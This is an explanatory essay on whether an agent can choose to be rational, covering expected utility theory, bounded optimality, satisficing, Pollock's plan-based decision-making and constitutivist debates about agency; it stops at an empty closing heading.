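# Can an agent choose to be rational? Learning, reasoning and design as routes to rational agency

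## What would it mean for an agent to choose to be rational?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes an organisation or a computer program. The orthodox rule is to pick the option with the greatest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes (how desirable the agent finds them), each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is about choosing the means to whatever ends one has.

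An agent could come to follow the rule in two ways. A designer could build it to do so, which makes rationality a design target, a property the designer specifies in advance. Or the agent could start out much as people do, with habits, half-formed preferences and some ability to learn, and later take up the rule, which we call adoption, because its own learning or reasoning led it to.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. A rational agent has coherent (non-conflicting) preferences and beliefs, and it chooses by expected utility. It may still have cruel aims or silly opinions, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality.

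### Expected utility and its axioms

The same entry works through an example with three holiday destinations. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. To find where Bangkok falls between them, imagine a lottery whose only prizes are trips to Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until you would be just as happy with the lottery as with Bangkok. Say this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. The lottery's expected utility is then

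(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4,

so Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 too. If a travel agent now offers you a lottery with even odds, its expected utility is only 1/2, and you should go to Bangkok. The numbers record nothing except relative strength of preference. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would come out at 4 and all your choices would stay the same.

The example takes for granted that people weigh lotteries in this way. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern filled the gap in 1944 by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. They set out conditions on preferences, known as axioms, of which three matter most here:

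- Completeness: faced with any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- Independence: an agent that likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam keeps that order when someone adds to both offers the same chance of a third thing.

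A more technical axiom, continuity, requires that some mixture of the best and worst of three options is as good as the middle one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility for some assignment of utilities. Their theorem covers lotteries with known odds. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents who supply their own probabilities, and showed that preferences that satisfy his axioms fix both the agent's utilities and the agent's degrees of belief.

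Each of the three axioms has critics, and their objections matter for adoption because an agent that reasons about the axioms might reject one. Someone may have no answer to whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This violates completeness, but it's hard to see what mistake they have made. Many theorists therefore ask only that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other axioms. Critics of transitivity imagine a buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, another by safety and a third by looks, and so ends up with circular preferences. The usual reply is the money pump, a series of trades that such a buyer would find acceptable one by one but that would leave them poorer.

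The French economist Maurice Allais introduced the best-known counterexample to independence in the early 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and you choose first between gambles 1 and 2, then between gambles 3 and 4.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
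| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take gamble 2 and then gamble 3. But the last column is the same for both gambles in each pair, and without it gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3 and gamble 2 to gamble 4. By independence, anyone who takes 2 over 1 should also take 4 over 3. People who take 2 and 3 can reply that gamble 1 puts a certain $2,400 at risk, while in the second pair they will probably win nothing with either gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rival decision theory that permits their choices. So an agent could think hard about how to choose, make no obvious error, and settle on a rule other than expected utility.

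### The standard and the procedure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences, not how the agent arrives at them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* compares this with arithmetic. Peano's axioms are the standard for whether a sum is right, but they don't describe how people think when they add, and they are no use as advice for teaching children to add. Children and adults may need different lessons, even though the same axioms determine whether both have added correctly.

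Choice is similar. An agent could meet the standard by assigning a utility to every possible outcome of an option, multiplying each utility by its probability, adding the results, repeating this for every other option and choosing the one with the largest total. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns against confusing this procedure with the rule of maximising expected utility. Someone walking to the shop to buy soap could at any moment turn round, break into a run, check their shoelaces or hum the national anthem, and nobody could work through the consequences of all these options. On Schwarz's reading, the rule does not require this, because it concerns only which acts a rational agent chooses, not how the agent decides on them.

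Stopping to calculate can even be less rational than acting at once. Suppose you can turn left, turn right, or work out which turn is better and then take it. The third option also ends in a left or right turn but takes more time and effort, so one of the first two will generally be better. This argument works for an agent whose beliefs already settle which turn is better. An agent that can't see everything that follows from its beliefs may learn something by calculating.

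Schwarz explains how an agent could meet the standard without calculating or relying on luck. Part of the explanation is that the theory's ideal agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs (philosophers call this logical omniscience), so it has nothing left to compute. Real people can use methods that take less thought than calculating. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning out of habit barely thinks about it, and brushing may well be the act with the highest expected utility. Once you have decided to go to the shop, carrying out the plan is usually best unless you learn something surprising. Habits and rules of thumb may therefore be efficient ways of maximising expected utility, at least while circumstances suit them, although psychologists often present them as alternatives to it.

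Some philosophers doubt that the standard and the procedure can be separated so easily. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three roles for decision theory, one of which is helping an agent reason its way to a solution. Bermúdez argues that a theory with suitable additions can't fill one role without filling the others, and concludes that no such theory fills any. The reviewer is less convinced. But if Bermúdez is right, a standard that no agent could use in its own reasoning would also be defective as a standard.

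### Behaving as if rational

An agent can behave as if it maximised expected utility without following that procedure or even knowing about it. This is called as-if rationality. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave the classic defence of the idea in 1948, arguing that expected utility theory could account for people's choices under risk whether or not anyone consciously did the calculations. By then, economists had begun to shift their attention from how people reason to what they choose. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making with limited information, time and computing power, thought the theory went wrong by making this shift.

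The dispute extends to what utilities are. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Most philosophers favour the mentalistic reading, and most economists the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021) is an exception among philosophers, arguing in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even theorists who want to explain choices by people's reasons should treat preferences as patterns of choice. On this view, people often choose for reasons without going through the mental steps that the model would suggest.

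What an agent would have to acquire to become rational depends on what preferences are. If they are patterns of choice, the agent's preferences are automatically complete, because an agent with two options must end up with one of them. If they are judgements about what is better, the agent may have to form further judgements before its preferences are complete.

Rationality is even easier to achieve if theorists can redescribe the options freely. Someone who makes Allais's choices no longer violates independence if the $0 in gamble 1 is redescribed as "$0, and the regret of having turned down a sure $2,400". With enough redescription, a theorist can fit expected utility to any behaviour, so every agent already counts as rational. Some theorists respond by restricting the descriptions that an agent may reasonably use. Others accept the consequence and treat expected utility as a way of organising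 what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. An agent can fall short of the standard and later meet it only on the first response, so asking whether an agent can choose to be rational presupposes some restriction of this kind.

### Three routes without a designer

An agent might become rational through the results of its own actions. For example, a creature that at first reacts at random may find that green things bring food and red things bring pain, and end up running towards green and away from red. With enough experience, its choices might track the size and frequency of rewards closely enough to fit expected utility, even though it never calculates expected utility. The creature chose each run but not the overall pattern, so its rationality is its own only in the limited sense that it came from the creature's experience and not from a designer. A more sophisticated learner can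 also find out which ways of thinking work best, such as planning carefully in strange situations and trusting habit in familiar ones. Experience then selects a decision procedure (the steps by which the agent arrives at a choice), and this counts as adopting the procedure even if the agent never considers it as such.

An agent can also choose to be rational by reasoning. Suppose a person reads about expected utility, finds the axioms convincing and starts making rough calculations before important decisions. Later they come across an objection, perhaps that tiny chances of enormous payoffs seem to outweigh everything else. They imagine how the rule would handle various cases, and keep it with some changes. This person represents the rule, uses it deliberately and can say why, so the choice is theirs in the sense that they endorse the rule for reasons. But it isn't like choosing a dish from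 a menu, because someone who finds an argument convincing can't simply decide to be unconvinced. Agreeing with a rule also doesn't guarantee following it. A person could accept the independence axiom in principle and still violate it the way Allais's subjects did.

The most literal case of choosing to be rational is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own decision procedure, beliefs or goals, or builds a successor that differs in them. The agent chooses among ways of deciding, but it makes that choice with its old procedure, so an agent with bad judgement could pick a bad replacement and be satisfied with it. A program that can edit its own code has more scope for self-modification than people, who can do it only crudely, for example by training themselves into a habit. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they should reason), points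 out in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* that humans lack fine-grained write access to their own brains.

A single agent could combine learning, reasoning and design. It might notice that its snap judgements turn out badly, conclude that a rule would do better, and rewrite itself to apply the rule. A designer may also build a learner because they expect it to become rational. The designer then specifies the learning process but leaves the decision procedure open, so the agent's share in the result is a matter of degree.

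### Core design or discovery

In the forum sequence *Meta-theory of rationality*, Wyeth approaches this question by asking which concepts a designer should put in the "root/core design" of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, and which the system should discover for itself. Wyeth also asks whether human thought has a core algorithm of this kind. A further question is when a theory of rationality helps us build agents, describe them or become better ones, and how closely those three answers should be connected.

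Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* sorts theories of rationality by what they evaluate. An action theory ranks acts, treating the decision maker as separate from the rest of the world and ignoring its internal workings. A policy theory ranks whole policies for choosing, in settings where the environment may be able to read the policy. An agent theory ranks physical agents, taking their limits into account. One example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which defines the best agent as the best program for a particular machine. Wyeth adds that a theory of the best possible agent might recommend completely rewiring the human brain, which is not much help to an existing human. A good design for someone building an agent from scratch could therefore be one that no existing agent can adopt.

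The partially observable Markov decision process is an example of a concept that designers could leave an agent to invent. In this standard AI model, the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action taken, and the agent sees the state imperfectly. Engineers have built many useful algorithms on it. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth nevertheless expects an AGI to use the model only to the extent that it has invented it for itself and found it useful, though the first AGI might have a built-in module for it. Wyeth is more inclined to put action theory in the core and let the agent work out more sophisticated theories on its own. Wyeth describes the post as an attempt to work through confusion, and leaves open how small the core could be while still enabling the agent to develop the rest.

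## Why do designers not simply build perfectly rational agents?

A designer who accepts expected utility as the standard could try to build an agent that carries out the whole calculation before every choice. Such an agent would be rational from its first decision and would have no rule left to adopt. But the calculation takes time, and the world changes while the agent calculates. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises its expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far. They conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

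### What perfect rationality would demand

A chess program could in principle follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best result. Russell and Subramanian call this calculative rationality, meaning that the program eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. But it may take 10^50 times too long, and under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose.

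Planning a journey can be just as hard. A round trip through 20 cities can follow about 6 × 10^16 different routes. Mathematicians have much better methods than checking every route, and have found the shortest route for some problems with tens of thousands of cities, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Assuming logical omniscience hides this work by treating it as already done. Leonard Savage recognized the difficulty in a 1967 passage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what they already know, so the theory requires them to be certain of it. They could comply only by computing it, even if the computation cost more than the bet was worth. Savage suspected that allowing for the effort of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

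The statistician I. J. Good suggested getting round the problem by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but hasn't told you. Even though you can't coherently doubt a mathematical truth, you can doubt what the accomplice will say, and so give each digit a probability of 1/10. Other theorists keep logical omniscience as the ideal and measure how far an agent's probabilities fall short of it. Neither proposal gives a designer a way to decide how long the agent should go on calculating.

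An agent may be unable even to keep its beliefs consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* repeats the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's calculation that an agent with 140 logically independent beliefs would have about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations to check, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.) Some methods are quicker than checking every combination, but again nobody knows one that is always quick.

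### Simon's two senses of rationality

Herbert Simon proposed holding agents to a different standard, procedural rationality. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the given circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If you want the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, prices and food composition determine which diet that is, and eating it is substantively rational even if you found it by luck. Whether you were procedurally rational depends on how you looked for it. Simon saw no point in prescribing the best solution to a problem if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort.

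Chess players search very selectively. They seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving, they recognise familiar patterns of pieces, and they stop when a move seems good enough. Simon calls this last habit satisficing. Someone looking for a flat could satisfice by deciding what rent, size and distance from work would be acceptable and taking the first flat that qualifies. They would not need to list every flat in the city or estimate the chance that one flat would still be available if they lost another.

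A designer can also satisfice by simplifying the problem. Simon and three colleagues needed a rule for setting a factory's production level, where each period's decision affects the next through the stock carried over. The general method for such problems required far too much computing, so they approximated the factory's costs with a quadratic function, which let them calculate the exact optimum easily. The resulting rule was optimal in the model, and they hoped only that it would give good decisions in the factory.

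Satisficing requires a threshold for what counts as good enough. A buyer with very low standards who takes the first car on the lot saves effort but may end up with a terrible car. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objects that choosing the threshold, and choosing which plans to consider at all, is a decision problem that may be no simpler than the original one. Simon grants that one could weigh the effort of computation against its benefits and calculate the best moment to stop, which would in theory turn satisficing back into optimising. He replies that the task has still changed, from describing the best choice to devising a workable way of making reasonable ones. Agents can adjust their own thresholds as they go, as chess players do when they raise and lower their aspirations while studying a position, but they lack a general account of where to set them.

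### Counting the cost of thought

In 1971, Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary expected utility maximisation, from type II rationality, which is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

Suppose an agent can act on reflex and earn 6, or search for its best option, which earns 10, but each second of searching reduces its payoff by 1. Searching is worthwhile only if it takes less than four seconds. A five-second search would leave the agent with 5, less than it would have earned on reflex. An agent with type I rationality and logical omniscience would earn the full 10 without searching, because it would already know which option was best.

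The choice is harder if the agent doesn't know how long the search will take. Suppose three seconds and five seconds are equally likely. Searching is then worth (7 + 5)/2 = 6 on average, the same as the reflex. If the agent knew the length in advance, it would search only when three seconds were enough, and would average (7 + 6)/2 = 6.5. So it should be willing to spend up to half a second finding out. But deciding whether to spend that half second also takes time, which starts a regress of deliberation.

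Russell and Subramanian think Good's definition of type II rationality is too demanding, because it requires an agent to pick the best available combination of deliberation and action. In chess with a time limit for each move, the agent would have to examine the positions that lead it to the best move before time runs out. Working out which positions those are can be harder than choosing the move. Good proposed a fairly simple, nearly practical method for chess, but it was far from optimal, and it's hard to see how an agent could justify using it if only the decision at hand counts. The method is justified by its use over many decisions. If the search in the example always takes three seconds, a designer can time it once and build it in, and the agent never has to consider the question.

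### The best program for a machine

This is the idea behind bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian define it with four ingredients:

- a machine M, which can run any program l in a set L;
- a class E of environments, in which each environment e has a probability p(e);
- a utility function U, which gives a value to every possible history of an environment;
- the value V(l, M, e), which is the utility of the history that results when M runs l in e.

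The program's value across the whole class is its average, weighted by probability:

V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × V(l, M, e).

A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in L has a higher value when run on the machine M in the environment E. Perfect rationality is defined similarly, but the comparison includes every conceivable way of responding to what the agent perceives, even responses that no program could produce in time. Only finitely many programs fit on a given machine, so at least one of them is bounded-optimal. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not try to identify the best one for chess.

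One example is an automated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and has to send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives and causes a jam. Its program is a sequence of decision procedures, each with a known running time and a known chance of reading the postcode correctly. The machine runs them in order until the next letter arrives or the sequence ends, then follows the completed procedure most likely to be correct. The best program depends on the kind of time pressure.

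| Time pressure | Best program | How the designer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline at a known moment | The single best procedure that finishes in time | By comparing the procedures |
| A fixed cost per second | The single procedure with the highest quality minus time cost | By comparing the procedures |
| A deadline at an unknown moment, with a signal when it comes | In general a sequence, from quick and rough to slow and accurate | By a calculation whose length grows with n²L, for n procedures with a total running time of L |

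The theorem about a fixed penalty per second covers the example of the reflex and the search. After subtracting the penalty for time, the reflex scores 6 − 0 = 6, and the search scores either 10 − 3 = 7 or 10 − 5 = 5. Russell and Subramanian also prove that the calculation for an unknown deadline is shorter when the deadline follows a uniform or exponential distribution, with the number of steps growing with n² or n³.

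Running two procedures in sequence can work better than running either alone. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. One procedure takes two seconds and is right 40% of the time, and another takes five seconds and is right 70% of the time. The probability of having a right answer before the letter arrives is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 with the quick one alone and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with the slow one alone. Running the quick one and then the slow one raises it to (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.41.

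Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, assuming that slower networks read more accurately. At the best rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

All these theorems assume that each letter is a separate problem and that the designer knows the running times, the qualities and the probabilities of the deadlines. The programs are also optimal only among sequences of the given procedures, so a machine that could run other kinds of program might do better.

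A further theorem relaxes part of this by using a learning algorithm to find the procedures and estimate their quality from examples. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate is within ε′ of the truth, the finished program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε′. Estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the program they pick and underrate a better one. Given enough examples, the bound holds with high probability if the environment stays the same and the procedures belong to a class that can be learned this way.

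Strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach for more complicated agents, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. In its worst-case version, a program has this property if, for some constant k, it does at least as well in its worst case on a machine k times as fast as any other program does on the original machine, once environments are complex enough. Computer scientists already ignore constant factors in speed when they judge algorithms, and Russell and Subramanian prove that asymptotic bounded optimality is equivalent to this standard when all that matters is getting a correct answer quickly. The weakness of the definition is that k might be enormous.

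The looser property lets a designer build a program without knowing what the time pressure will be. The designer takes good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and has the machine run them in turn. Because each deadline is double the last, the earlier programs together take less time than the next one. If the programs are strictly optimal for their deadlines, a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for the lost time. The last two theorems state when this works. Time pressure must not change how actions rank against each other, and the agent must know when to stop, either because it receives a signal at the deadline or because it has been given a target quality to reach. The target is an aspiration level like Simon's, though here the designer calculates it.

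In Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer does all the optimising. The utility function is external to the agent, which need not represent it. The learning algorithm is also outside the agent, unlike in later work on bounded inductive rationality. A mail-sorting agent, for example, decides where each letter goes but does not choose how it makes that decision. The exception they mention is an agent that learns but is too small to hold a program that stays good, which may have to rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete.

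### Agent and designer

Tash points out that designers have limits too. Finding the best program for speed chess on a given computer may be as intractable as finding the best strategy for an ideal player, so bounded optimality shifts the burden of calculation to the designer without removing it.

One response is to build the designer's role into the agent. The agent then has a base level that computes and acts, and a metalevel that chooses which computations the base level performs. Tash takes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which an agent bets on which of two products of five-digit binary numbers is larger. The metalevel weighs the effort of multiplying against the risk of a wrong guess. It can't do the multiplications first to see whether they are worthwhile, because the agent would then have done all the work it was meant to avoid. So the metalevel has to ignore some of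 what follows from the agent's own knowledge. But deciding what it should ignore is harder than the choice the metalevel makes, and assigning that decision to a still higher level creates the same problem there.

Tash concludes that rationality is a relation between an agent and a designer. The agent is an algorithm running in the world at a certain speed. A designer can call it rational by using a simplified picture of the problem to compare it with the other algorithms that could have run in its place. Judging whether the designer used their own time well requires treating the designer as an agent and evaluating them from outside.

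The roles are flexible, so the metalevel in Hacking's example is the designer of the level below. An agent can therefore choose a rational procedure for part of itself, on assumptions that it hasn't examined. Tash goes further and holds that nobody can apply a notion of rationality to themselves as a whole. This seems right about a complete self-assessment, since any method of checking one's methods will take something for granted, but it is less of an obstacle to improvement. A chess player who reviews last year's games and finds that they spent too long on their openings is judging an earlier self more or less from outside. They may be wrong to assume that next year's opponents will be similar, but they still have a good reason to change how they play.

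### Better plans without a best plan

In *Thinking about Acting*, the philosopher John Pollock also asks what someone should do given their actual cognitive limitations, rather than what an ideal agent would do. He starts from the claim that agents should choose plans, because the value of one action often depends on others. For example, a truck could carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, but at some risk to its springs, so making two trips may be better. Carrying the gold alone looks worse than carrying both until the agent considers it as half of a plan.

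Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* (2006) that an agent usually can't choose the plan with the highest expected utility, because there is no such plan. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivering it to office 1 is worth 10 and to office 2 is worth 9. If recharging its battery is worth 5, delivering to office 2 and recharging is worth 14, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. Delivering to office 1 and recharging is worth 15, which is better still, and the robot can keep improving either plan by adding errands.

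Only a plan for the agent's whole life would end this, and no realistic agent could construct one. An agent that distinguished just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would have to plan for 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. People get by without such plans. Pollock describes a puzzle with 300 blocks on a table and 300 chances to press a button. Each button makes a robot arm try to remove one particular block. A press costs $2 and a removed block earns $100, but half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. You may also pay $1 between presses to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that you should press each button once and never look. A first press is worth (0.55 × $100) − $2 = $53 on average, while trying again with a block that has already slipped is worth only $8. None of the decision-theoretic planning programs that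 Pollock surveyed could solve the puzzle.

Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. It then looks for changes, such as adding a plan, dropping one or replacing several at once. If M is the master plan, C a possible change and MΔC the plan that results, the agent should make the change if and only if

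EV(MΔC) > EV(M),

where EV is expected value. A robot truck that means to buy fuel at one station and then discovers a cheaper one should swap the plans, because adding the new plan to the old would send it to both. Satisficers may stay with the first plan that meets their threshold, whereas Pollock's agent keeps looking for improvements and acts on the best plan it has when the time comes. Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, describes decision-making of this kind as a process that never terminates and has no precise target.

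The agent can't recalculate its whole future whenever it thinks of an errand, so Pollock has it assume that it can add the values of two plans together unless it finds a conflict, such as both needing the same battery charge. If it often missed such conflicts, it would often make its master plan worse. At any given moment, Pollock's agent does something close to choosing the best of the plans it has thought of. One could object that this choice is enough by itself, since it keeps the idea of maximising and drops only the impossible search. But the theory adds a way of comparing plans of different scope, and a reason to treat every choice as provisional until the agent has acted on it.

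This agent has much more left to choose than the mail sorter, because its designer supplies a rule for improving plans but doesn't settle which plans it will end up with. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock is not persuaded that only agents that learn are really rational because the others just run a program. An agent that learns is also running a program, one that it did not write. But Pollock leaves open which method an agent should use to search for changes to its plans, and expects the best one to depend on the agent and the occasion. The principle also allows an agent to plan how to find a better way of planning. It could judge that plan as it would a plan to buy fuel, by how much it adds to the expected value of its plans as a whole.

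## Must an agent already be rational before it can choose anything?

Pollock's agent can plan to improve its planning only because it can already plan. This suggests an objection to the whole idea of choosing to be rational:

1. To choose, an agent must have beliefs about its options and aims that they might serve. It must also respond to reasons, so that what it believes and wants affects what it does.
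2. Only a rational agent has beliefs and aims and responds to reasons.
3. So any agent that can choose is already rational.
4. No agent can choose to acquire what it already has, so no agent can choose to be rational.

It's hard to see how anything could choose without beliefs or aims. The claim that only a rational agent can have them is more doubtful. Donald Davidson defended a similar claim by asking how we interpret each other, while Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman start from what it is to act.

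### What belief and action require

When you see a man pick up an umbrella, you may conclude that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. That conclusion is reasonable only if it fits with much else about him. If he also told you that the sky would stay clear and that he loved getting wet, you would no longer know what he believed about the weather. Davidson concluded that an interpreter can attribute attitudes to someone only by finding those attitudes largely coherent. *Mental Events* (1970) compares this with measurement. Just as we could not assign lengths to three rods if the first were longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first, we could not assign beliefs and desires to a person without a workable theory of how that person's attitudes fit together.

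This looks like a limit on interpreters, since a creature might have beliefs that nobody could work out. Davidson replied that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to what someone believes. Even if he was right, his argument requires only a broadly coherent background of attitudes. Davidson wrote about people who act against their better judgement, and he thought we could recognise such lapses only because most of the person's attitudes make sense together.

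Korsgaard and Velleman are constitutivists. In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), David Enoch, a leading critic of constitutivism, describes it as a family of views meant to ground norms in the standards, motives or aims that make something an action or an agent. For Korsgaard, the function of action is self-constitution, meaning that people make themselves into unified agents by acting. Berdini explains in a doctoral thesis on Korsgaard that a person's psychology must be organised in a certain way before an action is truly their own. This includes taking the means to one's ends. For example, someone who claims to intend to run a marathon but never trains or enters one only wishes to have run it.

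Velleman holds that action aims at self-understanding. In one of his examples, you are walking up Fifth Avenue when you realise you don't know why, so you stop until you remember.

The norms these theories support are much weaker than those of expected utility theory. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, gives a typical one: you are irrational if you intend to do something, believe that a certain step is necessary for it, and don't intend to take that step. Someone who makes Allais's choices violates independence, but can still obey this norm and understand what they are doing.

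Constitutivists also have to leave room for mistakes. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, mentions the worry that if obeying the norms makes someone an agent, only perfect agents can exist and nobody can be criticised for breaking the norms. As Ferrero states the view, someone stops being an agent only by systematically failing to be guided by the norms, so an agent that breaks them occasionally is still an agent and can improve.

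### Why be an agent at all?

Even if some rational norms do come with agency, Enoch asks in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) why anyone should care. The rules of chess determine how you may move a knight, but they give you no reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent except that it lacks the aim that constitutivists consider essential. If you tell it that its movements don't count as actions, it answers that it is happy with "shmactions". To persuade it, you would have to give it a reason to be an agent, and the rules of agency can't supply one. If a shmagent could weigh up whether to become an agent, it would be choosing rational norms before it was bound by them, which the objection rules out.

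Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, can't be set aside while you think about whether to take part in it, because asking for reasons and weighing them is already an exercise of agency. A shmagent that argues its case is therefore an agent. One that only produces the words, without asking for or weighing reasons, poses no challenge.

Enoch also considers an alienated agent, who takes part in agency under protest. Someone might move chess pieces at gunpoint without trying to win, and Ferrero agrees that this person isn't playing chess. But pretending to play is still an intentional action, so the person is still exercising agency.

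Ferrero accepts that this excludes the shmagent from the argument without refuting it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers constitutivists a simpler defence by arguing that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent.

In *New Shmagency Worries* (2019), Leffler agrees that an agent's attempt to become a shmagent is self-defeating, but argues that some shmagents may never have been agents in the constitutivist's sense. *Rationality, Shmationality* describes imaginary Martians whose beliefs and desires cause their movements, but who have no built-in commitment to Korsgaard's principles. They are intelligent and can reflect on what they do, so they could ask whether to adopt those principles.

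A constitutivist might answer that agency is worth having. Leffler replies that the value of agency may not favour it over something very similar, such as following the norm about means and ends except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays. That value may even favour irrationality, for example when a burglar will spare your family only if you are incoherent.

These cases are a problem for anyone who wants the norms to bind every possible agent, and Leffler suggests that constitutivism may be easier to defend without that requirement. They are less of a problem for adoption. An agent deciding how to think needs to compare norms only in the circumstances it expects to face, and it has no reason to expect Tuesdays to differ from other days. The Martian case even suggests that an agent can consider a principle without already being committed to it. But the Martians can consider it only because they can weigh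 reasons, and on this point Ferrero's argument seems right.

### Is there any reason to be rational?

An agent that can weigh reasons may find none for becoming more coherent, a possibility Niko Kolodny raised in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). Suppose you intend to catch the last train and believe that you must leave now to catch it, but you do not intend to leave. You could remove the conflict by going, by giving up the trip or by finding out that there is a later train. You may have a good reason to do one of these, perhaps because a friend is waiting for you. Kolodny doubts that you have any further reason to remove the conflict simply because it is a conflict.

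Part of Kolodny's case concerns mistaken beliefs. Someone who believes, without evidence, that they ought to hand their savings to a stranger would be irrational not to intend to do it. If requirements of this kind always came with reasons, a foolish belief would create a reason to act on it. He explains differently why people feel bound by rationality. When someone believes they have a conclusive reason to do something, it seems to them that they have one, and they feel bound by this apparent reason.

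If Kolodny is right, an agent needs an ordinary reason to become coherent, such as wanting to stop missing trains. It can then decide how much coherence is worth to it, given what it wants. Constitutivists leave the agent less to decide, because they think the norms of agency apply to it whatever it wants.

### Enough rationality to want more

Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) describes how little rationality an agent needs in order to have beliefs. It must do some of the things that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs, and sometimes remove inconsistencies among them. Cherniak agrees with Davidson that a creature that did none of this would have no beliefs. But he doesn't require an agent to take every appropriate action, draw every useful conclusion and remove every inconsistency. No finite creature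 could do that, as his calculation about an agent with 140 beliefs was meant to show.

A minimally rational agent can deliberate about becoming more coherent. Suppose a manager puts the chance of finishing a project by the end of February at 40%, and in another meeting puts the chance of finishing by the end of March at 30%. These estimates conflict, because a project finished by the end of February is also finished by the end of March. The manager sees this, wants plans that work, and decides to write down future estimates and check them against each other. This requires some beliefs, an aim and the ability to spot one kind of conflict, but not coherent probabilities for everything else, or even coherent preferences.

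The premise that only a rational agent has beliefs and aims is plausible if "rational" means minimally rational, but false if it means fully coherent. The objection has to use the stronger meaning, because the agent would be trying to become fully coherent, or at least more coherent than it is. With the weaker meaning, the objection proves only that an agent can't choose to become minimally rational.

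The objection is right that an agent doesn't choose its first ability to weigh reasons. People owe this ability to birth and upbringing, and a machine owes it to its designer or its training. Ferrero notes that children grow into full agency gradually, through browbeating and manipulation as well as simple argument, so there may be no clear moment at which a child begins to have a say in how it thinks. An agent can later decide whether to keep the ability, but it will be using that ability to decide. An agent could also be rational enough to have beliefs but not to improve them. If the manager couldn't see that the estimates conflicted, for example, nothing would prompt a change.

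### An agent that governs its own reasoning

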